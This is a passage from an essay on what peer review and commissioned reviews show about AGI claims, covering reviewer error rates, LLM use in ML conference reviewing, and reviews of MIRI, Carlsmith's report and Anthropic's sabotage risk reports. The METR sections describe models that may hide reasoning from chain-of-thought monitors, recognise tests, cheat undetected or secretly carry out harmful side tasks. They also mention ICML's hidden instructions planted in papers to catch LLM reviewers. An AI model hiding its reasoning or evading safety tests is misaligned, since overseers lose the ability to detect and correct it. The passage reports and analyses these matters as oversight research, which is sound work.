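In *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (2008), Schroter, Black and colleagues ran a larger test with 607 BMJ reviewers. Each reviewer received three papers, each containing nine major and five minor errors of method. The reviewers found on average 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, or about 30%. They most often noticed biased randomisation, meaning a faulty way of assigning patients to treatments. Over 60% of the reviewers who recommended rejection reported it, but fewer than 40% of the others did. Training some reviewers between papers helped only slightly. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*, a review of such trials, reports that BMJ reviewers spent just under two hours on a paper.

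The counts probably understate what reviewers noticed. In *The peer review drugs don't work*, published in Times Higher Education, Smith reported a similar test in which none of 300 reviewers spotted more than five of eight planted errors and a fifth spotted none. Trisha Greenhalgh, a professor of primary care at Oxford, replied in a letter that she had been one of the 300. She had told the journal that the paper could probably never be published, listed three fatal flaws, and offered to look for more if the editors wanted them. They never asked, so she would have scored at most three out of eight, though her review should have led the journal to reject the paper.

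Her objection is a good one for reviewers who recommended rejection, but not for those who let the paper through, who had found fewer errors according to Schroter and colleagues. Reviewers also miss a great deal in unaltered papers. *Four Proposals to Help Improve the Medical Research Literature* cites a study of real clinical trial reports in which reviewers identified only a fifth of the reporting deficiencies.

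These rates give a rough likelihood ratio for passing peer review. Suppose a paper has one major error, each of three referees has an independent 30% chance of finding it, and the paper passes if all three miss it. The chance of that is 0.7³, or 34%. If a sound paper always passes, then passing has a likelihood ratio of 1/0.34, or about 2.9, and raises a 20% belief that the paper is sound to 42%. But errors differ in how hard they are to find. If each referee has a 55% chance of finding half of them and only a 5% chance of finding the other half, the average is still 30%, but three referees now miss 47% of errors. The ratio falls to 2.1, and belief rises to only 35%.

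Nobody has run the same test on papers about AGI. Trained reviewers of medical trials can check for a standard list of faults, such as problems in how the experimenters assigned patients to treatments. Referees have no such list for arguments about how future machines will behave, so they probably miss at least as much.

### Machine-learning review in 2025 and 2026

The conferences that would referee most technical claims about AGI now receive far more papers than in 2021. Submissions to NeurIPS rose from 9,467 in 2020 to 21,575 in 2025, according to The Decoder's *Over 100 fake citations slip through peer review at top AI conference*. The conference run by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence received nearly 29,000 papers for 2026, about twice as many as the year before, and its programme committee tripled to 28,000 people, according to Verma (2026) in *Can AI Help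 Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* Verma adds that graduate students and other early-career researchers do much of the reviewing. Many of them will know the methods in a paper well, but few will have studied AGI forecasting.

GPTZero, a company that detects AI-written text, checked 4,841 papers accepted for NeurIPS 2025 and found at least 100 invented references in 51 of them, about 1%, according to The Decoder. One paper cited a source by "John Doe and Jane Smith". GPTZero was promoting a citation-checking tool, so it had a reason to publicise the problem, but anyone can confirm that a reference doesn't exist. An invented reference shows that several referees read the paper without looking up that source, and a reader can't assume that they looked up the others, though this doesn't make the paper's results wrong.

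Some referees have also had large language models (LLMs), the technology behind chatbots, read papers for them. *Скандал в света на ИИ*, an article in the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa, relayed a report in *Nature* about the International Conference on Learning Representations, whose 2026 meeting drew 19,490 papers and 75,800 reviews. Pangram Labs, another company that detects AI-written text, scanned them all and estimated that AI had written 21% of the reviews entirely, though such detectors make mistakes. One of its researchers said that AI-written reviews tended to give higher scores. If that is right, and the increase doesn't depend on a paper's quality, acceptance becomes weaker evidence of quality.

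The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) tried to control the use of LLMs in peer review in 2026. It banned some reviewers from using them and allowed others limited help. The organisers then hid instructions in the papers they sent out that would make an LLM insert telltale phrases into its review, as Semafor's *AI conference rejects papers over AI use* explains. They flagged about 800 reviews by people under the ban and rejected about 500 papers on which those people were authors, according to *Information Transit Got the Wrong Man*, a blog post that calls the whole reviewing process already meaningless. A rejection from ICML 2026 may therefore reflect an author's conduct as a referee rather than the quality of the paper.

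*Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Dudík, 2026) reports an experiment at the same conference, involving over 24,000 papers and 17,000 reviewers. For a subset of the papers and reviewers, the organisers chose at random which of the two policies applied. The choice had almost no effect on scores, decisions or reviewers' confidence, although reviews under the permissive policy were 5.5% to 7% longer. In an anonymous survey afterwards, 22.5% of the reviewers under the ban admitted using an LLM anyway, and 36.5% of those under the permissive policy admitted at least one use that it forbade. Because so many reviewers broke the rules, the experiment mainly measures the effect of the policy and can't show how LLM use itself affects the quality of reviews.

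### AGI claims that referees have judged

Academic journals have published arguments about superhuman AI for well over a decade. In 2010 David Chalmers defended the singularity hypothesis, the claim that AI systems able to improve themselves will rapidly become far more intelligent than people, in the *Journal of Consciousness Studies*. The journal published a special issue on the subject in 2012, and Chalmers wrote a reply to his critics. Some of them, including the philosopher Jesse Prinz, doubted that "general intelligence" was a clear enough idea to support the argument. The donor of 2010 had wanted SIAI's ideas examined in this way. He could have learned most from the exchange after publication, when critics signed their objections and Chalmers had to answer them in public.

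Chalmers's argument relies on a premise that deserved more attention from the original referees. This premise, which he called the proportionality thesis, is that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If so, a machine 10% more intelligent than its designers can design one that is at least 10% better again, and the gains compound. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, points out that Chalmers supported the thesis with a single comparison. Chalmers suggested that the computing pioneer Alan Turing was only somewhat better at design than an average person, yet designed a computer, while the average person designed nothing of importance. Thorstad replies that one case from the earliest days of computing can't show that the pattern will last, because the easy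 discoveries were still to be made. He adds that Turing's gift was for design in particular, and many people at least as intelligent couldn't have done what he did.

Thorstad argues that growth in machine intelligence will probably slow down. He gives three reasons. First, good ideas become harder to find. In the 1950s a billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, yielded over forty new drugs approved by American regulators, but by the 2000s it yielded fewer than one. Second, a single bottleneck can limit a whole process. If nine-tenths of an algorithm's running time is eliminated and the rest can't be reduced, the algorithm runs only ten times faster. Third, he cites research in which exponential growth in computing power produced only linear gains at chess, weather prediction and other tasks. Defenders of the hypothesis can accept all of this and still argue that growth would continue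 long enough for machines to far surpass people. Thorstad replies that their claim is extraordinary, so they must supply the evidence.

*Philosophical Studies*, a leading philosophy journal, accepted the paper in March 2024. In a footnote, Thorstad thanks an anonymous referee for pressing him to discuss scaling laws, the measured relationships between an AI model's error rate and its size, training data and computing power. Referees are good at noticing existing research that an author needs to address, but they couldn't have told Thorstad what researchers would measure next. He had written that nobody had yet supplied a plausible measure of performance that grew exponentially. A year after the paper was accepted, METR published its time-horizon results, which show roughly exponential growth. Critics dispute how much can be inferred from those results about intelligence in general, but anyone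 who relies on Thorstad's statement now has to address them.

Refereed journals have therefore published both a defence of the singularity hypothesis and an attack on it. This is normal in philosophy, where referees recommend papers for making a significant argument well, even if they think the conclusion is false. A journal's acceptance of a paper for or against the hypothesis is mainly evidence that the argument is worth reading, and on its own should barely change a reader's mind about the hypothesis.

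### What a rejection means

A group outside academia may suspect that journals reject its work because of who wrote it. Smith describes an experiment that gives this suspicion some support. The psychologists Douglas Peters and Stephen Ceci took 12 papers by authors at prestigious institutions, replaced the names with invented authors and institutions, and sent each paper back to the journal that had published it. Three journals recognised the paper, and eight of the other nine rejected it, citing poor quality. If each of those nine papers had an even chance of being accepted again, as accepted papers did at NeurIPS, eight or more would be rejected only about 2% of the time. But the journals may have been much more selective than NeurIPS, and Peters and Ceci did not resubmit any papers under the original names for comparison. Bias and ordinary inconsistency could both have played a part.

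Outsiders rarely learn why a journal rejected a paper, but a referee publicly explained the rejection of a paper on functional decision theory. Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares proposed this theory of rational choice in a 2017 paper. Under the theory, an agent should choose as though it were settling what its decision procedure does everywhere, including in other people's predictions of it. Suppose a blackmailer threatens only people he predicts will pay. According to the theory, the victim should refuse even after receiving the threat, because people whose procedure is to refuse seldom receive one.

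The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz refereed the paper for a philosophy journal and published his assessment on his blog in 2018. He had recommended another round of major revisions, but the paper had already been through one, and the editors rejected it. Schwarz thought the paper made a significant point but explained and defended it too poorly to publish. Separately, he thought the theory was wrong. Someone who is already being blackmailed can't choose never to have been blackmailed, so Schwarz saw no reason for the victim to consider that outcome. Defenders of the theory answer that an agent with a policy of refusing will do better over its life, which is true if blackmailers predict well. The dispute is over whether a theory of rational choice should judge the single act or the policy behind it.

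In 2020 the *Journal of Philosophy*, one of the most respected in the discipline, published "Cheating Death in Damascus", a defence of the same theory by Soares and the academic philosopher Benjamin Levinstein. Neither the earlier rejection nor this acceptance was the profession's verdict on the theory. Schwarz's published reasons are far more useful than either decision, because a reader can follow the blackmail example, see which part of the theory he objected to, and judge whether its defenders have an answer.

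### Specialist AGI venues

AGI researchers also have their own conference series, Artificial General Intelligence, which began in 2008. Springer publishes its refereed proceedings, which included a paper by Yudkowsky in 2011. Most of the referees are trying to build AGI or think about its consequences, so they know the subject better than a randomly chosen machine-learning reviewer would, and are more likely to notice that an idea is old or that a definition fails. But nearly all of them already believe that AGI is possible and worth studying. Sceptics who think the field is misguided seldom volunteer to referee.

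How much this matters depends on the claim. A mathematician who expects AGI soon can check the theorems in MIRI's paper on logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements not yet proved, as well as any other mathematician can. But an insider is likely to find the claim that AGI is near reasonable whether the argument for it is good or bad, so on that question insiders may be close to what Goldman called non-discriminating reflectors. Outside venues can have the opposite fault, since a referee who thinks all talk of AGI is science fiction may reject good and bad papers alike.

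### Should AGI forecasts have to pass peer review?

Groups that forecast AGI mostly publish on their own websites, and some critics argue that this is why weak forecasts have become influential. Peer review is meant to catch errors before publication, make authors qualify claims that go beyond their data and stop the worst work from appearing. The critics say that the conclusions of *AI 2027* depend more on its authors' modelling choices than on data, and that referees would have objected to this and to the use of METR's time-horizon graph to predict AI capabilities in general. If a forecast had been peer reviewed, readers who couldn't judge it themselves would at least know that somebody competent had examined it.

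Smith took nearly the opposite view of publishing in general, suggesting that journals might do better with a quick, light review followed by open criticism from everyone. Lisa Wells, whose letter appeared with Greenhalgh's, replied that open publication doesn't by itself separate good work from bad. She noted that physicists and mathematicians post papers online before any review, and that a reader has to know the subject to tell which ones are good. Her point is especially strong for AGI, since most people who read the forecasts don't know the subject.

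Forecasters can reply that peer review is too slow. Smith wrote in 2006 that many journals took more than a year to review and publish a paper. *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, described events expected within about three years, so a review that long would have used up much of the time in which a warning could be useful. The delay is a good reason to publish a forecast before it is reviewed, but a poor reason never to submit it, because authors can post a forecast and send it to a journal on the same day. Conferences are also faster than journals, and NeurIPS took four months in 2021.

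Qualified referees are harder to find for forecasts of AGI, which may combine machine learning with economics, statistics and guesses about how governments and companies will behave. Hardly anyone is expert in all of these, but an editor could choose one referee for each part. A statistician could notice that a model gives nearly the same date whatever data goes into it, even without having a view about AGI. But he would be most likely to notice this by running the model with different inputs, which referees seldom do, so the critics are probably too optimistic about what ordinary refereeing would have caught.

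Forecasts also fit badly into existing journals. Machine-learning conferences select for new methods or results and philosophy journals for arguments, and neither has an established place for a long scenario about the next five years. Beygelzimer and her co-chairs mention venues such as *PLOS One*, where referees judge whether work is technically correct and leave its importance to readers. These would suit a forecasting model better, though probably not the scenario built around it. Smith describes how the medical journal *The Lancet* would review study plans and promise to publish the results of those it approved, whatever they were, if the authors followed the plan. Forecasters could likewise submit their method before they calculate a date, so that referees couldn't favour a method because they liked its answer.

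Referees are fallible, but an author who wants a journal to accept his paper has to answer their objections or change the text. In 2010 SIAI could ignore any critic. Having to respond to criticism is a stronger reason to submit forecasts than the hope that referees will catch most of the errors. Readers benefit only if they can see the objections and the answers. NeurIPS publishes the reviews of papers it accepts, while many journals keep theirs confidential. A group that submits a forecast could ask the journal for permission to post the referees' reports and the group's replies, even if the paper is rejected.

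## Reviews commissioned from outside experts

Journal referees advise on whether to publish a paper, but a funder needs to decide whether research deserves money, and it can choose reviewers and questions for that purpose. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making project run jointly by staff of GiveWell and the foundation Good Ventures, commissioned such a review of MIRI in 2016. Both organizations then published detailed accounts of it, including what MIRI had expected the reviewers to write.

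### Open Philanthropy's review of MIRI

By 2016 MIRI worked mainly on Agent Foundations, its programme to develop a mathematical theory of how a reliable AI system should reason and make decisions. The programme fitted no established academic field, and Open Philanthropy found it hard to judge. Open Philanthropy asked MIRI for five noteworthy results from the previous 18 months, with a preference for work by newer staff, because it wanted to know what an additional researcher would contribute. Older work might also have involved Paul Christiano, one of Open Philanthropy's own advisers.

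Christiano and three other technical advisers, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei, divided up the four written papers so that two of them read each one. Open Philanthropy also commissioned reviews from eight outsiders, seven computer science professors and a graduate student, though the numbers it gives for each paper add up to seven. The fifth result was confidential and not yet written up, so MIRI presented it in person to Christiano and to Daniel Dewey, the programme officer for AI risk. Dewey spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's agenda. At the end, staff and advisers met for a day to compare impressions.

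*Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews* (Soares, 2016) includes an email from Nick Beckstead, who led the investigation. Beckstead wanted the outside reviewers to assess how reasonable the arguments were, how new and difficult the results were, and how much they added to the understanding of reasoning under computational limits. Only the advisers had to say whether such work would reduce the risk from AI.

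Three of the papers have public reviews, collected in Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016). "Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL" was received most favorably. HOL is a formal logic in which a computer can check proofs, and the paper concerns a program that must verify a new version of itself before installing it. Gödel's theorems prevent such a logic from proving its own consistency, so the authors stacked layers, each of which needs a slightly stronger mathematical assumption than the layer it checks. The one outside reviewer called the results an important milestone and estimated that about 20 people in the world had the background to begin such a project immediately. The reviewer also noted that nobody had yet tried the method on an actual self-updating program.

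The advisers judged the same paper's quality separately from its usefulness. One thought it looked like the most impressive MIRI work he knew, but rated it less promising than usual as safety research because he expected AI systems to reason mostly by rules of thumb, not by proving theorems. The other called it a meaningful step forward and about as promising as other safety research he had seen proposed.

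"Inductive Coherence" was about giving probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has proved or refuted. For example, nobody knows the 10^100th decimal digit of pi, but it seems sensible to give each digit a probability of about one in ten. One of two outside reviewers found the paper clear and its theorems apparently correct, but uninteresting. This reviewer said the algorithm would be hopelessly slow, and that someone who stopped it early could not tell how far its answer was from the final one. The other reviewer was "not extremely impressed". An adviser thought the paper was better written than most conference papers, but he objected that its guarantees concern what a system does eventually, while a real system has to act after a limited time. He added that he might well have misjudged the result.

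"Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays" received the harshest reviews. It is about predicting the outputs of computations that take longer and longer to finish, which increasingly delays the feedback. One outside reviewer found several problems in the proof of the main result, though they could probably be fixed with considerable effort. The other wrote that the paper added very little to existing knowledge. The reviewers disagreed about how hard the work was. One thought an expert, such as a junior professor, would need a couple of weeks to reproduce the results and a month or two to write a correct proof, while the other thought a competent graduate student could derive the results in a day or two.

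Open Philanthropy did not publish the reviews of the fourth paper, an unfinished draft called "Optimal Predictors", and described them only as very mixed. It concluded that the reviewers had found the work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive", with the HOL paper as a notable exception. It said its advisers considered the reviewed output comparable to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years, and thought a supervised student would be much more productive.

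The comparison is less precise than it sounds because it covers only the results that MIRI submitted, and Open Philanthropy's preference for newer staff influenced that selection. But MIRI had not held back much work. Soares later wrote that MIRI had produced only ten papers on its technical agendas between January 2015 and March 2016.

The advisers also doubted that solving the Agent Foundations problems would be crucial to making AI safe. They strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning, the training of large neural networks, produced transformative AI within 20 years. Open Philanthropy called its low opinion of the agenda's potential "particularly tentative", partly because Christiano, who had thought about the subject longest, was the most optimistic.

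Open Philanthropy decided against giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have paid for four to six more researchers, and gave it $500,000 instead. The amount reflected more than its assessment of the research. Open Philanthropy also credited MIRI with early work on the problem of giving AI systems the right goals, and wanted to compensate senior staff for the time the review had taken. It thought a case could be made for any annual sum between zero and $1.5 million, and chose one that would signal its attitude accurately. The write-up explains at length why the funder was unconvinced, but a reader who knew only that the grant was MIRI's largest to date would have taken it for an endorsement. MIRI (2016) described the reviews as "generally negative" and most of the criticisms as reasonable.

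### What Soares predicted

Beckstead had asked MIRI to predict the reviewers' verdicts so that Open Philanthropy could better interpret the results. Soares gave probabilities that an outside reviewer would find each paper "bad", "meh" or "good". The reviewers did not use these labels, so the last column of the table involves some judgement about what they wrote.

| Paper | Bad | Meh | Good | What outside reviewers wrote |
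|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL | 25% | 65% | 10% | One review, good |
| Inductive Coherence | 20% | 60% | 20% | Two reviews, both meh |
| Asymptotic Convergence | 35% | 57% | 8% | Two reviews, both bad |
| Optimal Predictors | 40% | 35% | 25% | Unpublished; "very mixed" including the advisers |

MIRI said that the reviews mostly matched these predictions, which it had made with low confidence. The overall mood did match. For the five public outside reviews, his figures imply an average of 0.7 good, 3.0 meh and 1.4 bad, and the actual counts were one good, two meh and two bad.

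Soares did much worse at predicting which paper the reviewers would like. The probabilities he gave to the five verdicts that occurred multiply to 0.0044. Someone who knew nothing about the papers and gave each label one chance in three would have scored 0.0041. If the more critical review of "Inductive Coherence" counts as bad, Soares scored clearly worse than that. Five reviews are too few to say much about his skill as a forecaster or to support a claim that MIRI understood its reviewers well, and he had warned that he hadn't thought hard about the numbers.

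Soares wrote that he would be quite surprised if the reviewers found serious technical flaws, but one reviewer reported such flaws in "Asymptotic Convergence". Soares conceded that the proof was "a bit lax", and his colleague Jessica Taylor posted clarifications on two of the disputed points. The reviewer had also objected that the proof applied a bound to a random number when the bound was valid only for a fixed one. Soares didn't mention this objection separately in his published comment.

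Soares correctly predicted that reviewers would complain that the paper did not use its field's standard simplifications. One reviewer asked why the authors had not considered the simplest existing method, which gives more weight to forecasters that have done well so far. Soares replied that the paper contains an example designed to defeat that method. The other outside reviewer had read the section with the example and doubted that the section's argument was correct. A mathematician could settle this by working through the example.

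### Whether any verdict could have counted against MIRI

According to Open Philanthropy, MIRI had warned that reviewers would probably be unimpressed without much more discussion than they had time for, whether or not MIRI had made real progress. If the warning was exactly right, an unfavourable review would have a likelihood ratio of about 1, so it should not have changed anyone's mind and could not count against MIRI.

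Yudkowsky had given a reason for the warning in an email that Soares reprinted. He expected the ideas that eventually make AI safe to have very simple cores, so a reviewer who hadn't struggled with the problem for years would think, "Oh I could have thought of that." This is plausible, because a good definition often looks obvious once it's written down. But an obvious idea of no value gets the same reaction, so Yudkowsky's argument is a reason to discount the complaint that the work looked easy but isn't evidence that the work was valuable.

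Soares's figures imply that the unfavourable reviews are limited evidence against MIRI's progress. He believed that MIRI had made progress, so his figures are roughly his estimate of how reviewers react to real progress. On those figures, a reviewer has an 80% chance of not calling "Inductive Coherence" good and a 92% chance of not calling "Asymptotic Convergence" good. Even if reviewers never praised worthless work, the four unfavourable reviews of these papers would have a combined likelihood ratio of 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.92 × 0.92, or 0.54. They would lower a reader's belief in MIRI's progress from 50% to 35%, and by less if the reviewers shared the same prejudices.

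If academics instead recognised half of all valuable work of this kind, the same four reviews would lower that belief from 50% to 6%. The dispute is therefore about how often competent outsiders miss good foundational research. Soares's figures cannot settle it, because they were guesses by someone with a stake in the matter. Correctly predicting a bad review also doesn't show that the review was wrong, since a bad review may be predictable because the reviewers are prejudiced or because the work is weak.

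Some evidence suggests that the reviewers could tell good work from bad. They praised the paper that required the rarest skills and found gaps in a proof that MIRI had thought sound. Dewey argued in 2017 that the reviewers had described the papers' aims accurately. He would have expected cruder, more dismissive reviews if they had not understood MIRI. He knew the advisers well and was more confident that their opinions came from technical judgement.

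There is also evidence for MIRI's side. Soares later admitted that he had handled Dewey's questions badly, and that a summary Dewey wrote midway through revealed many misunderstandings. Soares had also meant to warn Open Philanthropy that these papers were weak evidence of MIRI's technical ability, but its staff thought he doubted only the outside reviewers. He commented that neither "Inductive Coherence" nor "Asymptotic Convergence" was compelling alone, and that they interested MIRI because the simple ways of achieving the papers' two aims were incompatible. He would have given another paper, which Open Philanthropy did not include, a more than 40% chance of a "good" review.

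Gregory Lewis, who has argued for epistemic modesty, found this defence alarming. Open Philanthropy had spent a great deal of time on its review and had involved outside experts as well as Dewey and Christiano, who had both previously worked with MIRI. Lewis struggled to imagine a fairer hearing. If MIRI could not persuade people like Dewey, he thought, it looked more like a mystical tradition than a research group. Lewis was right that the defence is less credible after a long review. A reviewer who is unimpressed after two hours may have missed the point, but that is much less likely after 100 hours of reading and conversation.

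The warning therefore weakens the outside reviews but doesn't make them worthless, and it is a much weaker reason to discount Dewey's opinion. MIRI's position would have been stronger if it had also named a verdict that would lower its confidence. Soares came close to this when he said he would be very surprised if an adviser understood both the result and why MIRI cared about the problem, and still thought the result irrelevant to that problem. One adviser wrote that "Asymptotic Convergence" hardly addressed the obstacle at all, but he also wrote that he wasn't entirely sure what obstacles MIRI had in mind. His review therefore didn't quite meet Soares's condition, and it would be hard to say what review would have met it.

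### One enthusiastic reviewer in 2017

The confidential fifth result became the paper on logical induction. "Inductive Coherence" described probabilities that respect logical relationships, so that two statements that exclude each other cannot both be likely. "Asymptotic Convergence" described a way to learn from patterns, such as how often similar statements had turned out to be true. Logical induction does both. It treats probabilities as prices in a market for bets on mathematical statements. The prices meet its standard if no reasonably fast trading program can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss. The paper proved that an algorithm can meet this standard, though the algorithm is far too slow to use.

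MIRI argued that the two earlier papers had led directly to this result, so they had been steps in the right direction even if reviewers could not see it. This is a fair point about the papers, since a reviewer can correctly judge that a paper contains little without being able to know what its authors will do next.

In 2017 Open Philanthropy raised its support for MIRI to $3.75 million over three years. One main reason was a very positive review of logical induction by a machine-learning researcher who was interested in AI safety and regarded as outstanding by peers. Open Philanthropy had not previously found anyone with those qualifications who was comparably excited about MIRI's technical work. It was still sceptical of the research, given the balance of its advisers' opinions. But it worried less than in 2016 that a large grant would look like a strong endorsement, because it had by then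 made several other grants in the field. The new grant of $1.25 million a year depended on MIRI raising the other half of its budget elsewhere, according to MIRI's *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project*.

How strongly one enthusiastic review supports a piece of work depends on how many people the funder asked. Suppose a well-qualified researcher has a 20% chance of being very enthusiastic about valuable work and a 5% chance of being very enthusiastic about work of little value. If the funder picks one researcher in advance and that researcher is very enthusiastic, the likelihood ratio is 4 in favour of the work being valuable. If ten researchers read the work and exactly one is very enthusiastic, the ratio is about 0.85, which is slight evidence against its value. With one enthusiast among nine readers, the ratio is about 1, so the reviews are almost no evidence either way.

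Open Philanthropy did not say how many qualified people had assessed logical induction. The advisers' continuing scepticism counts against the new review. The views of the academics who were lukewarm in 2016 count less, because they had read different and weaker papers.

Open Philanthropy said that the case for a "nontrivial chance" of the research being extremely valuable had become more robust, not that the research was probably valuable. One well-informed enthusiast is better evidence for the first claim than for the second, since nearly all researchers might reasonably ignore an idea that has a one in ten chance of mattering a great deal. A funder who can afford many such bets may be right to pay for one, even though MIRI's approach still probably won't work.

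Lewis had bet Carl Shulman $1,000 at even odds that Open Philanthropy's next review of MIRI would not be more favourable, with the loser donating to the winner's choice of charity. Lewis lost, and Shulman chose MIRI. Lewis took the result as a sign that MIRI was doing better than he had supposed. He deserves credit for staking money on his criticism and publicly admitting he lost, but the bet was about what a funder would say. One reviewer's opinion strongly influenced the outcome, so the result adds almost no evidence beyond what that reviewer had already told the funder.

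MIRI has since become much more pessimistic about its own research. In December 2020 it announced that a set of research directions it had started in 2017 had largely failed. Those projects were mostly unpublished and separate from Agent Foundations, so the announcement was not an admission that the 2016 papers had failed. In January 2024 MIRI said that technical research on AI safety, including its own, was very unlikely to succeed in time, and it made policy and public communication its priorities. Today's most capable AI systems are also products of deep learning, and Open Philanthropy's advisers had thought the agenda least likely to help with such systems. Their doubts look better supported now than they did in 2017. This doesn't show that MIRI was working on the wrong problem, because a group can fail to solve an important problem.

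None of these reviews tested MIRI's predictions about AGI. Nobody asked the professors when it would arrive or whether it would be disastrous by default. Someone can doubt MIRI's research and still accept some of its warnings, as Dewey, the programme officer, did in 2017. He put the chance that MIRI's most theoretical work would be very helpful at around 10%, but agreed that advanced AI would probably have a huge impact and that some plausible mistakes in its design would be catastrophic. Anyone who cites the "unsupervised graduate student" verdict to dismiss MIRI's warnings is applying it to a claim the reviewers did not examine.

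### The reviewers of Carlsmith's report

Open Philanthropy did commission reviews of a prediction about AGI a few years later. In 2021 Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher on its staff, wrote a report on whether AI systems that seek power would cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. He split the claim into six premises and gave each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones were true:

- It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that are highly capable, make plans and understand their strategic situation (65%).
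- People have strong incentives to build them (80%).
- Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would, but are still attractive to deploy (40%).
- Some deployed systems seek power in ways that do great damage (65%).
- This grows until humanity has permanently lost control (40%).
- The loss of control is an existential catastrophe (95%).

Multiplied together, these give about 5%.

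Open Philanthropy published the reviews with Carlsmith's replies, and most reviewers signed their names. It also asked reviewers for their own probabilities. Soares put the overall risk at more than 77%. David Thorstad, the philosopher who later argued against the singularity hypothesis, put it at 0.00002%, or one in five million. Several others gave figures of about 10% or less.

Soares's figure is almost four million times Thorstad's, and there is no neutral way to average them. Their ordinary average is about 38%, while their geometric mean, the square root of their product, is about 0.04%. Some forecasters prefer methods closer to the geometric mean because the ordinary average practically ignores the difference between one in a thousand and one in a million. The median of the whole panel avoids this problem but depends on whom Open Philanthropy invited, and it would have been very different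 with a few more reviewers like Soares.

The range is strong evidence that competent people can read the same careful argument and reach different conclusions. At most one of the two extreme reviewers can have been close to a reasonable probability, and a layperson cannot tell from the numbers which one. A reader who was certain of Carlsmith's 5% should therefore become less certain, but the spread gives no clear reason to raise or lower the estimate.

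The individual premises are more useful because readers can see from them whether a reviewer rejects the claim that such systems are coming, or accepts it and expects engineers to control them. Readers can then look for experts on that question, much as Lewis recommended. A known weakness of the format is that multiplying many probabilities can easily make the total too low, for example if the author forgets that the later premises are more likely when the early ones are true. In 2022, about a year after first publishing an estimate, Carlsmith raised it to more than 10%. The change was small compared with the disagreement among his reviewers, but it doubled the risk he reported.

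### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Laboratories have started to commission reviews of claims about existing models. In 2025, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* argued that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low risk of sabotage, meaning autonomous actions by a misaligned model that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. Anthropic asked METR, the non-profit that measures time horizons, for public comments on the report. Anthropic therefore both wrote the case under review and chose the reviewer. It described the exercise as practice for obligations it might later have under its own safety policy.

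METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes the access Anthropic gave METR. METR received the unredacted report in August, along with a critical review by an internal Anthropic team, sample data from safety tests and some of the evidence behind an earlier decision about the model's capabilities. It drew up a checklist of assumptions for Anthropic to confirm, asked for more detail in five areas, and tried to verify the answers by interviewing employees who had not seen them. It managed to interview only one, who said nothing substantially inconsistent with the answers.

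Anthropic corrected a mistake after METR asked about it. Models like Opus 4 write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and monitors can read it for signs of bad intentions. If training penalises a model for what it writes there, the model may learn to leave suspicious reasoning out. Anthropic had first told METR that such pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. Ordinary referees, who would have had only the manuscript, could hardly have discovered this.

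An earlier draft of METR's review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues. The final version lists 9 minor and 3 significant ones, partly because Anthropic had changed the report in response. METR also added some new issues, so it dropped more than the difference between these totals. One remaining disagreement was whether Opus 4 might have learned to behave badly, or to recognise a test, without writing any reasoning about it. METR thought this was possible but unlikely to create much risk, because the model was so limited. It agreed with the report that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was low.

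METR had signed a non-disclosure agreement, and Anthropic checked the review before publication. According to METR, the check was meant only to protect confidential information, and Anthropic changed nothing. That is reassuring about this review, but readers can't tell whether the prospect of future access made METR less critical.

METR's next review, *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), covered Claude Opus 4.6 and was more critical. METR again agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible", but said it was "uncertain" about a central step in the argument, the claim that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from Anthropic's tests. METR thought the model could probably recognise many of the test scenarios as artificial, and it had seen misbehaviour, such as cheating, that the tests had not caught. It also objected that the main evidence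 for a limit on the model's ability to work autonomously was a small survey of Anthropic's employees.

METR agreed with Anthropic in both reviews, but the change in its reasoning is more informative than the agreement. For Opus 4, most objections did not undermine the conclusion because the model's abilities were limited. For Opus 4.6, limited abilities gave weaker support, and METR admitted it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. That evidence was public, so some of METR's confidence did not come from its special access.

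METR reviewed two drafts of the Opus 4.6 report and recommends that readers consult its review of the earlier draft, because that review judged the report as Anthropic first submitted it (METR, 2026). METR followed the same practice in May, when it reviewed a section of another Anthropic report on the risks from AI that automates research (METR, 2026). Journals could usefully copy this practice, because when only the final version is public, readers can't tell whether a group argued carefully from the start or needed its reviewer to fix its argument.

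METR withdrew or downgraded several objections because of explanations that Anthropic gave in private correspondence and did not add to the report. For example, Anthropic told METR that its experiments on whether Opus 4.6 could secretly carry out a harmful side task had methodological problems and had probably overstated the model's ability. This made METR slightly less worried about that ability, but slightly more inclined to expect unnoticed errors in Anthropic's other experiments. Readers have to trust how METR weighed these considerations, but they wouldn't know the considerations existed if METR had published only its verdict.

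A new model or a new customer could also make these verdicts out of date within months. METR only "mostly" agreed that the low risk would extend to the similar future models that Anthropic's report was meant to cover. It wanted Anthropic to add the condition that no other major AI developer was using a Claude model at scale with weaker safeguards.

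## Criticism that nobody commissioned

Most critics of AGI groups work without a commission, special access or any promise of a reply. They choose their own targets, so they can raise questions that a funder would not think to ask, but they can also spend months attacking a claim the group never made.

### Karnofsky's questions to SIAI

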